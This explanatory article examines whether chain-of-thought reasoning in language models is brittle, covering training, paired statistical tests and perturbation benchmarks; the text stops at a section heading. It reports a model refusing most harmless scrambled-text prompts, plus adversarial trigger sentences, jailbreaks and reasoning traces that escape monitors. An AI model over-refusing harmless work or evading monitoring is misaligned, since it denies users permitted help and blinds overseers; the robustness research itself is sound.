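# Brittle chain-of-thought reasoning in AI models and how to build defences that survive it

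## What thinking aloud, grounding and brittleness mean

In chain-of-thought reasoning, an AI language model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. The text of one such chain of steps is called a reasoning trace. Researchers at Google popularised the method in 2022 as a prompting technique. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write long chains of thought without being asked, and these reasoning models now solve research problems in mathematics. Critics say the reasoning is brittle, meaning that a change that should matter little or not at all can make it much less accurate. This criticism matters beyond mathematics because developers also use written reasoning as a defence, to keep a model's behaviour safe or correct when inputs are unusual or hostile, and a defence built on brittle reasoning may be brittle too.

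### Why writing steps helps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it computes which token should come next, adds that token to the end, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define this as a recursion. In slightly simplified notation, if $T_0$ is the user's question and $F$ is the function that takes a text to its next token, then

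$$T_i = T_{i-1} \cdot F(T_{i-1})$$

where the dot joins two pieces of text end to end. Everything that carries over from one round to the next depends only on the text so far.

Each round sends the text through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A layer can do a lot in parallel, but some calculations need more steps than one round allows, with each step depending on the result of the one before. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because each partial result becomes part of the input, and the layers can use it when they run again.

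*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can compute. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle however long the input grows. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network lies outside that class, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, little changes. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine (a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads). With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer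 solves in polynomial time. The proof uses the written tokens as memory: each token records one move of a simulated computer, and the model looks back through the record to find what that computer last stored at a given place.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found the same pattern in practice. When they trained transformers on serial tasks without written steps, the networks either needed a very large number of layers or failed. The theorems are about what some setting of a network's weights could compute, not whether training finds that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between the theory and real trained models a central challenge for the field.

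*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more; how many does it have? The model answered 27 when the prompt included a sample problem with only its answer. When the sample problem also showed its working, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. Because the 3 was already in the text, the last step required only one addition.

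Earlier researchers had trained models on written-out solutions, which are expensive to collect. Wei and colleagues instead put eight worked examples in front of each question. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, this more than doubled the score of Google's largest model at the time. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with no chain. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, but didn't help on commonsense questions.

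Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens helped simply by giving the model more computation. They had models write a row of dots in place of the steps. In another variant, the models wrote the steps after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no chain at all, so for those models both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered.

### How developers train a reasoning model

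The most detailed public account of the training is for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models were trained in much the same way, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods.

In the first stage, developers collect problems with written solutions and adjust the model's weights until it tends to produce similar solutions. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports "thousands" of these starter examples, while the textbook puts the number above 100,000; the exact make-up of the set is not public. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that some of the examples came from an earlier DeepSeek model and were then corrected by human annotators. This stage mainly teaches a format and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), keeps the later training stable.

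The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For each question DeepSeek's model wrote 16 attempts. A verifier, meaning a program or procedure outside the model that checks an answer, compared the final result with the known one or ran the submitted code against a set of tests. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

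$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and "std" is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, the scores don't change how likely any tokens are.

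This second stage goes beyond imitating examples, because it rewards the model for reaching the right answer and, with equal weight, for correct formatting. DeepSeek-AI deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning that leads to the answer. The company also trained a sister model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning without the worked examples first. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, it began to go back over earlier steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Nobody had given R1-Zero demonstrations of how to check its work, although it had still learned to imitate a vast amount of human writing in its original training.

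Rewarding only the final answer can lead a model to methods that no annotator wrote down, but it can also reward a bad argument that happens to end on the right number. It does not ensure faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. It also makes traces harder to read. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, and when DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language in R1, performance fell slightly.

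Two stages is a simplification, since DeepSeek went through the cycle twice. After the first round of reinforcement learning, it did a second round of imitation, on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added rewards from models built to capture human preferences only in the final 400 of the last round's 1,700 training steps.

### The claim in four steps

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, turn the complaint about brittleness into an argument. Hendrik Kempt works in applied ethics at RWTH Aachen University and Alon Lavie in language technology at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper, from January 2026, is philosophical and reports no experiments of its own. The argument runs as follows:

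1. Models reason by imitating the process of thinking out loud, testing the lines of thought they produce and revising them.
2. They lack grounding and common sense.
3. Because of this lack, their reasoning is brittle.
4. Safety measures must therefore take account of the brittleness.

Grounding connects words to what they are about through perception, action or an outside check. A person who uses the word "hot" has touched hot things, but a model trained only on text has processed the word only alongside other words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise contrasts statistical connections that allow useful predictions with grounded, conceptual understanding.

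The first step fits the first stage of training better than it fits the second. Kempt and Lavie describe rewards for checkable answers, but they give more room to human rankings of solutions, and they conclude that models learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners and then refining the result. In DeepSeek's recipe, most of the improvement comes from the refining, and preference-based rewards are added late. Even then, another DeepSeek model, not a person, compared the answers for helpfulness. "Imitation" fairly describes where the process starts and what the traces look like, but it describes less well how the model came to get the answers right.

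The third step contains two claims: that the reasoning is brittle, and that missing grounding makes it brittle. Experiments can settle the first. The second is much harder to show, because brittleness might also come from other causes, such as too little variety in the training examples. Someone building a safeguard can act on the first claim without knowing whether the second is true. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy.

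Kempt and Lavie see three opportunities for safety now that models work in steps. A model can correct itself while it is still reasoning, whereas earlier systems could at best filter a finished output. It can check its draft against verified facts retrieved from a knowledge base. A separate model can also monitor the reasoning as it unfolds, though they concede that such measures may be costly and can fail. The dangers they name come from the same abilities. A model that reasons well can also reason about harmful subjects, or about how to get around its own restrictions and those of other models. Its traces may drift into shortcuts that people cannot read. Filler text did not help the models of 2022, but in later work it has sometimes served in place of written steps, which leaves a monitor with nothing to check. A model without common sense may present a badly wrong conclusion as a logical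 argument. The danger increases when a model carries out plans in the real world, because it could do damage in completing its task without any ill intent.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with the third step of the argument. Self-correction depends on the same reasoning that the paper calls brittle. Retrieved facts come from outside the model, but the model still has to check whether its draft agrees with them. A monitoring model may well share the weaknesses of the model it monitors, particularly if developers trained both in the same way.

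### Ordinary variation and hostile search

Kempt and Lavie describe reasoning models as "easily tripped by improper inputs or jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a request designed to get output that the developer has forbidden. In the same paper, they expect these models to become robust enough for wide use. The two statements are compatible because "robust" can mean two things.

Average-case robustness concerns ordinary variation. Users misspell words, rephrase questions and add details that have no bearing on the answer, and the quantity of interest is the share of such variants that the model gets right. Worst-case robustness concerns an opponent who searches for failures, and then a single failure that the opponent can find is enough. For a question $x$, let $p$ be a permitted change to it, and let $c$ be 1 if the model answers the changed question correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

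$$R_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_p\,[\,c(p(x))\,], \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_p\, c(p(x))$$

The first is an average over the changes that normal use produces, while the second is the lowest value over every change the opponent could make.

The gap between them can be very large. Most users would call a model reliable if it handled 99% of variants correctly. An opponent who tries 100 variants at random against that model has about a 63% chance of hitting at least one failure, and with 500 tries the chance is above 99%. Real opponents learn from their failed attempts, so they usually need fewer. Developers test for this separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, puts jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model processes) under a "Robustness" heading, apart from the capability assessments.

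A model can be highly capable and still brittle. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. That score is an average over a fixed set of questions in their original wording. It does not directly measure how the model would do if someone altered the questions, let alone if an opponent chose the alterations. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reports of "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models alongside their gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and these results are compatible. A model can also be weak without being brittle. If it gets 30% of questions right both before and after a rewording, it is weak, but the rewording has not shown it to be brittle.

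## How to measure whether reasoning is brittle

To test for brittleness, a tester writes a second version of a question with a perturbation (a deliberate, controlled change), gives the model both versions and marks the answers. Over many such pairs, the accuracy drop is the share of originals the model gets right minus the share of changed versions it gets right. The retention rate is the share of questions solved in their original form that the model still solves after the change. Both figures need a measure of spread over repeated samples, because models choose tokens partly at random and can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

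### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs and gets these counts:

| | Changed version right | Changed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 164 | 16 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 |

The model correctly answers 180 of the original questions and 168 of the changed versions, so accuracy falls 6 percentage points, from 90% to 84%. It solves the changed versions of 164 of the 180 questions it originally got right, a retention rate of 91%.

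A drop of 6 points might be luck. To find out how likely that is, the tester sets aside the pairs with two right answers or two wrong ones, since they don't favour either version. That leaves 20 pairs in which the result flipped, 16 of them for the worse. If the change made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that 20 tosses split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 is

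$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{20}{k} \Big/ 2^{20} = \frac{2 \times 6196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.012$$

This is McNemar's exact test. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 180 out of 200 with 168 out of 200 using the usual test for two proportions would get a p-value of about 0.07, and would report no significant effect at the customary 0.05 threshold.

The two tests disagree because the usual test treats the two sets of questions as unrelated, so it has to allow for the chance that one set is harder. Pairing reduces that chance, because a hard question is normally hard in both versions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, attributes the greater power of paired tests to this control for difficulty. In the example, the margin of error around the 6-point drop is about 4.3 points with pairing and 6.6 without it.

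Both flip counts are worth publishing, not just the difference between them. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the same test to models that read breast scans, and noted that the counts in the two directions can both be large and nearly cancel. Accuracy then hardly moves, although the change altered many answers.

Some testers write many variants of each question, but those variants are not independent evidence. Apple's GSM-Symbolic benchmark, for example, has 5,000 questions, made up of 50 variants of each of 100 originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran 20 of the 25 models Apple had tested and analysed the results with a statistical model that gives each original question its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. A simpler remedy is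 to resample whole groups of related questions when calculating the margin of error, as *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) does in its study of small changes to French text.

A drop in retention can overstate the effect of a change to the questions. A model solves some questions by luck on the first run, and it will miss a few of those on a second run even if the wording stays the same. The tester should therefore run the original questions twice. If 95% of solved questions stay solved on a plain rerun and 91% stay solved after the change, the change accounts for only about 4 points of the 9-point loss.

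### Choices in designing a test

The narrowest change is to reword the problem. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) does this as a teacher might for a new exam, keeping the numbers and the answer fixed, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in accuracy. Changing the numbers too is a better check for memorised answers, but it can make the arithmetic harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the layout of competition problems using rules that a short program can reverse, and tells the model which rule it used. This leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the model has to unscramble the text before solving the problem, and few real users write that way.

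It also matters whether a program, a person or a language model writes the changes. A program makes the same change every time and anyone can check its work, but it can only make changes that somebody has reduced to a rule. People write more natural variants, but slowly. A language model is fast, but its rewrites may be unusually easy for other models to read. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrases by OpenAI's GPT-4o did little harm to scores and sometimes raised them, and suggests that the rewriting may have standardised the language. In the same study, a model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, everything needed to answer the question was still there.

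Taking more samples per question reduces noise but takes more compute. If a model solves a question 80% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is 40 percentage points after one run and 10 after 16. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their estimate of the variation due to wording includes ordinary randomness, and they treat it as an upper bound. Golikov and colleagues took 8 samples per problem from commercial models and 16 from open ones. To estimate an average over many questions, using a fixed number of runs on new questions usually reduces noise more than repeating the same ones, but identifying which particular questions are brittle requires repeats.

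Random variation between samples matters most when a tester reports the worst result from several changes. For a problem that a model always solves in its original form, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) calls the model's success "spurious" if accuracy falls by 25 points or more under any of seven kinds of rewrite. If a model solved every version 95% of the time, so that the rewrites had no effect, its success would still have about a one-in-three chance of being called spurious with eight samples of each version.

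The tester must also set a token limit. A low limit costs less and may match how a company will use the model, but a high one makes the test less likely to measure the length of the model's reasoning instead of its quality. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens for their scrambled problems and counted any answer that reached the limit as a failure. That is reasonable for a product test but harder to defend as a measure of reasoning.

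### How a test can mislead

*The change makes the problem harder.* Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in the original questions. Once they allowed for this, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant for about half of the eight models that had shown one. The models they tested are all fairly small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but with any model it is easy to mistake the effect of harder problems for brittleness.

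*The question becomes ambiguous or unsolvable.* Testers often add a supposedly irrelevant detail to a question, but it is hard to write one that really is irrelevant. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one model wrote 945 such details and another classified only 117 of them as irrelevant. On those 117, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Unsolvable questions are a fair test only if the tester gives credit for recognising that they are unsolvable. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* deliberately includes some, and the correct response is to report that no solution exists.

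*The output stops early.* A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a correct solution gets the same mark as one that reasoned badly. If the changed version of a problem takes more tokens to solve, truncation alone can lower accuracy.

*A refusal or an unreadable answer counts as an error.* Refusals, not failed reasoning, explain the 52% average drop that Golikov and colleagues recorded for Claude Opus 4.6. Formatting problems can also lower scores. In one comparison in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a fact-checking model scored 95.3% on the answers that a program could read, slightly ahead of a fine-tuned version at 93.2%. But the program could not read 281 of the first model's 750 answers, and counting those as errors reduced its score to 59.6%. Testers should report right, wrong, refused, cut-off and unreadable answers separately.

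*The test was in the training data.* If a model has memorised the original questions, its score on them is too high, and the drop on the variants reflects memorisation as well as brittle reasoning. If the variants were in the training data too, the drop may disappear even though the model is no more robust. Questions written after the model was trained avoid both problems.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

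Several of these errors came up in an argument that began in June 2025, when Apple researchers reported that reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had turned to puzzles because they suspected that published maths benchmarks had leaked into training data. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better. The researchers used four puzzles:

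- Tower of Hanoi: move $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a row with one empty space, in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing: take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
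- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones.

*The Illusion of Thinking* took 25 samples at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and used a simulator to check every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and at larger sizes the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) and almost never with eight (255 moves). It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took the results as further evidence that reasoning models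 don't reason reliably beyond what they have seen in training (*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Communications of the ACM).

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. It argued that the longest Hanoi solutions would not fit within the token limit, and that models sometimes cut their lists of moves short and gave length as the reason. It also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

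Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, which Lawsen later called a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. The main error, in an early version, was putting the largest Hanoi puzzle that would fit in 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. The correct figure is 12 or 13, and Lawsen conceded that most models collapse well before that. The point about River Crossing was correct. The program is weaker evidence, because code for Hanoi is common in training data and a model can reproduce it without being able to carry it out.

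Apple's researchers responded with a revised version that dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and said their main findings still held. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the models reached their output limits, which is a good answer to the objection about those limits. Turning off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1 didn't prevent the collapse. Accumulated slips don't explain the results well either. If a model finishes 96% of five-disk puzzles and slips equally often on every move, it should finish about 71% of eight-disk puzzles, but Claude finished almost none.

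*The Illusion of Thinking* also claims that models can't follow a procedure they have been given, but this claim is less secure. The procedure for Checker Jumping is a trial-and-error search with backtracking, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reran two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials at each setting. To avoid the length problem, it asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed from about eight disks, which supports Apple's finding. On River Crossing, the paper used only solvable versions, and the model had little trouble with three pairs, where the models Apple tested had failed. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this is less impressive than it sounds because one can ferry two pairs over, bring one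 pair back and repeat. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three.

### Why harder puzzles measure something else

A brittleness test using the Tower of Hanoi would keep the number of disks the same and rename the pegs, or start the tower on a different peg. Adding a disk is not such a minor change, because it roughly doubles the number of moves, and a person working without notes would make more mistakes too. Apple's curves show how long a task a model can carry out before it fails. That is useful to know, and later researchers have used the puzzles for this purpose. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy in the prompt and tests whether a model can execute it.

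One of Apple's findings comes close to such a test. In the shortest solution for 12 disks, the first 1,023 moves are exactly the full solution for 10, because the two largest disks stay where they are. The two extra disks should therefore make no difference during those moves, yet Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks and went wrong before move 50 with 12. Apple didn't set this up as a paired comparison, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

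## Changing the wording or numbers of a question

The most common test of brittleness changes the surface details of a question. Researchers have tried four main kinds of change, and the table applies each to an invented question: "A stall sells pens at €3 each. How much do 4 cost?"

| Kind of change | The question afterwards | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant addition | A stall sells pens at €3 each. It opened in 1998. How much do 4 cost? | €12 |
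| New names or numbers | A kiosk sells maps at €5 each. How much do 6 cost? | €30 |
| Small edit that alters the method | A stall sells pens at €3 each, and every fourth pen is free. How much do 4 cost? | €9 |
| Scrambled text, with the decoding rule supplied | .hcae 3€ ta snep slles llats A ?tsoc 4 od hcum woH (The letters of each sentence are in reverse order.) | €12 |

If an edit changes the method needed to solve a question, a model may fail simply because the new problem is harder. The other edits leave the underlying problem unchanged, so a large drop in accuracy after one of them is a sign of brittleness.

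### Early tests: distracting sentences and a family riddle

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy problems from GSM8K. One problem is to work out Jessica's age from information about her friend Claire, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father. The team varied the sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of its number to produce 58,052 questions, called GSM-IC.

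With a chain-of-thought prompt, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95 of the 100 original problems. But with every prompting method the team used, at most 18% of the problems a model had originally solved stayed solved under every type of added sentence. This is a worst-case measure, so occasional random errors can lower it sharply.

Added sentences lowered accuracy more when they shared names with the original problem, while the size of the added number hardly mattered. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped, and so did taking more samples. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one was right up to 99.7% of the time, so the models could usually solve the problem but didn't do so reliably. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details also make some children and adults worse at solving problems, so being distracted by them doesn't by itself distinguish models from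 people.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later generated problems from graphs of linked quantities to control exactly how many distractors each problem contained. The distractors led models to follow the wrong chain of quantities and make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors reduced the effect, even on problems outside the range of the training set, which suggests that this weakness depends at least partly on a model's training.

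*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tests models on a single riddle: Alice has some brothers and some sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt.

Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and several never were. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, at 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 43%. Accuracy also varied widely with the numbers in the question. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother.

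As a control, Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many girls there were in total in the same kind of family, which requires the same sum. Nearly all the models got this right, including some that had scored zero on the riddle, so they could add one and identify Alice as a girl. The remaining difficulty seems to be counting sisters from her brother's position.

Taking a majority vote over many samples would not have fixed this, because on the hardest versions the models' answers clustered on the same wrong number. Adding the redundant statement that Alice is female raised the average score, but the swings between versions remained. The design's weak point is that the four versions differ in word order as well as numbers. Two mention the brothers first and two the sisters, so either the numbers or the word order could have caused the swings.

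### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Apple's GSM-Symbolic, with its 50 variants of each question, tests new names and numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, ran it on 25 models. They also built a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
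|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between sets of variants, and Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

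The statistical objections concern the drop in scores on questions with new names and numbers. Apple's test compared scores on the 50 sets of variants with the original score as if the original were exact, but that score rests on only 100 questions. In the best-known critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and two co-authors argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores. The differences are not significant under that test.

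In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a question should get every renamed version right, so any inconsistency suggests a lack of understanding even if average accuracy doesn't change. Gemma2-9B did fail some renamed versions of questions that it had solved in their original form. This is a fair defence of the claim that models are inconsistent, but it doesn't support the separate claim that their accuracy falls.

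Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in only 8 of 20 models, then tested those eight with four other prompts. Two prompts reworded the sample solutions, and two asked for a short program instead. In five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four new prompts. For these five models at least, the effect depended on the original prompt as well as on the altered questions.

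The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic probably explain some of the drop, but not all of it. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations Gemma2-9B wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. For a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by nearly 8.

One of the largest drops in the published results looks like a clerical error. The base version of Gemma-7B falls from 50% to 25.6% on the variants, but the instruction-tuned version, which started at 33%, has the same variant score and margin of error as the base version.

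The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large for the statistical objection to explain, and the dispute there is about the questions themselves. In the best-known one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Still, a reader might well wonder why the question mentions the small kiwis if they count like the others.

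o1-preview made a less excusable mistake on a question that asked what a customer should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. It took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

The 2026 replication described in the previous section tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published. GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy as it had in Apple's test, but the drop was no longer significant once the ambiguous clauses were removed. So a large part of the 2024 result may have come from ambiguous questions rather than a weakness that later models have overcome. But Apple never released its own clauses, so nobody outside the company can check how many were ambiguous.

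### Edits that defeat the old method

Some edits look small but make the original method useless. You can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in total. The same trick works for the numbers from 1 to 200. If the question asks for the sum of the *prime* numbers from 1 to 100, only one word has been added, but the trick gives an answer far from the correct 1,060.

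*MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes simple and hard edits to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. The original method still works after a simple edit, while a hard edit changes as little text as possible but requires a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower in accuracy on the hard edits than on the originals, and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 13 points lower.

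*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that the hard edits also make the problems more complex, so not all of this is brittleness. The wrong answers are better evidence. A model that makes a mistake while using a suitable new method has failed on a harder problem, whereas one that keeps using the old method has treated the question as a familiar one despite the changed wording. The second kind of failure is more worrying for anyone relying on a model's reasoning, because every step of the trace can be fluent and correct even though it answers a different question from the one asked.

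CatAttack, also from 2025, returned to irrelevant sentences and looked for short remarks that raise the error rate of reasoning models whatever maths problem they are added to. One of them, a fact about how much cats sleep, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Nobody could mistake this remark for part of the problem, so CatAttack avoids the main objection to GSM-NoOp.

The researchers picked these sentences because they caused errors, so the result shows what an opponent could achieve rather than what happens when ordinary users ramble. A relative increase can also sound larger than it is. If a model gets 2% of problems wrong, doubling its error rate lowers its accuracy by 2 points. That drop could matter a great deal for a safeguard that handles millions of requests, but it is much smaller than the collapses reported in 2024.

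### Scrambled competition problems

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* of Golikov and colleagues applies 13 reversible changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Substituted words | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives; words replaced by their opposites; words inside meaningless wrappers, such as "3(p)" for "p" |
| Two problems mixed together | Alternating line by line, word by word or character by character |
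| Reversed order | Of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters within each word |
| Text laid out in a grid | In a zigzag across several rows; around the edge of a rectangle; in a horizontal "snake"; in a vertical "snake" |

One of the problems begins "Let p be the least prime" and goes on to ask about numbers of the form $n^4 + 1$ that $p^2$ divides. In a horizontal snake, the text runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on. With dots for spaces and rows of eight characters, the opening becomes:

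```
Let.p.be
ael.eht.
st.prime
```

In a vertical snake, the text runs down the first column, up the second and down the third:

```
L.be.t.e
epehlspm
t..teari
```

The benchmark treats the whole problem this way. A person with a pencil could decode either grid. The vertical one is much harder for a language model, because the model reads text in tokens and this layout breaks nearly every word into scattered letters.

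Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, including three commercial ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The other five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Across the 13 changes, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open-weight models.

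All the models handled substituted words fairly well, but the open-weight models did badly when the change broke words into letters. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored zero both when two problems alternated character by character and on the zigzag. Layout affected even a strong model's score. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to about 1%.

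The open-weight models failed in different ways. On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per attempt and got nothing right. The limit was 32,000 tokens, so many of its attempts were probably cut off. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, so most of its failures there were probably wrong answers rather than unfinished ones.

Golikov and colleagues infer that the open-weight models have "overfit" their reasoning to standard formatting, meaning that it works only on text laid out like their training examples. The results fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the models can't decode the text and never get as far as the mathematics. Their good scores on substituted words, where there are no letters to reassemble, favour the simpler account. The gap between open and commercial models may also owe something to size. (Golikov and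 colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, an experiment that belongs with the next section's tests of the reasoning itself.)

Claude Opus 4.6's 52% drop came mostly from refusals, and it refused the great majority of prompts that involved rearranging characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters mistook scrambled text for a jailbreak attempt. If they are right, the result is more relevant to defences than to reasoning, because the model would have a high over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses) on an unusual kind of input.

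### Messy text, and whether reasoning helps

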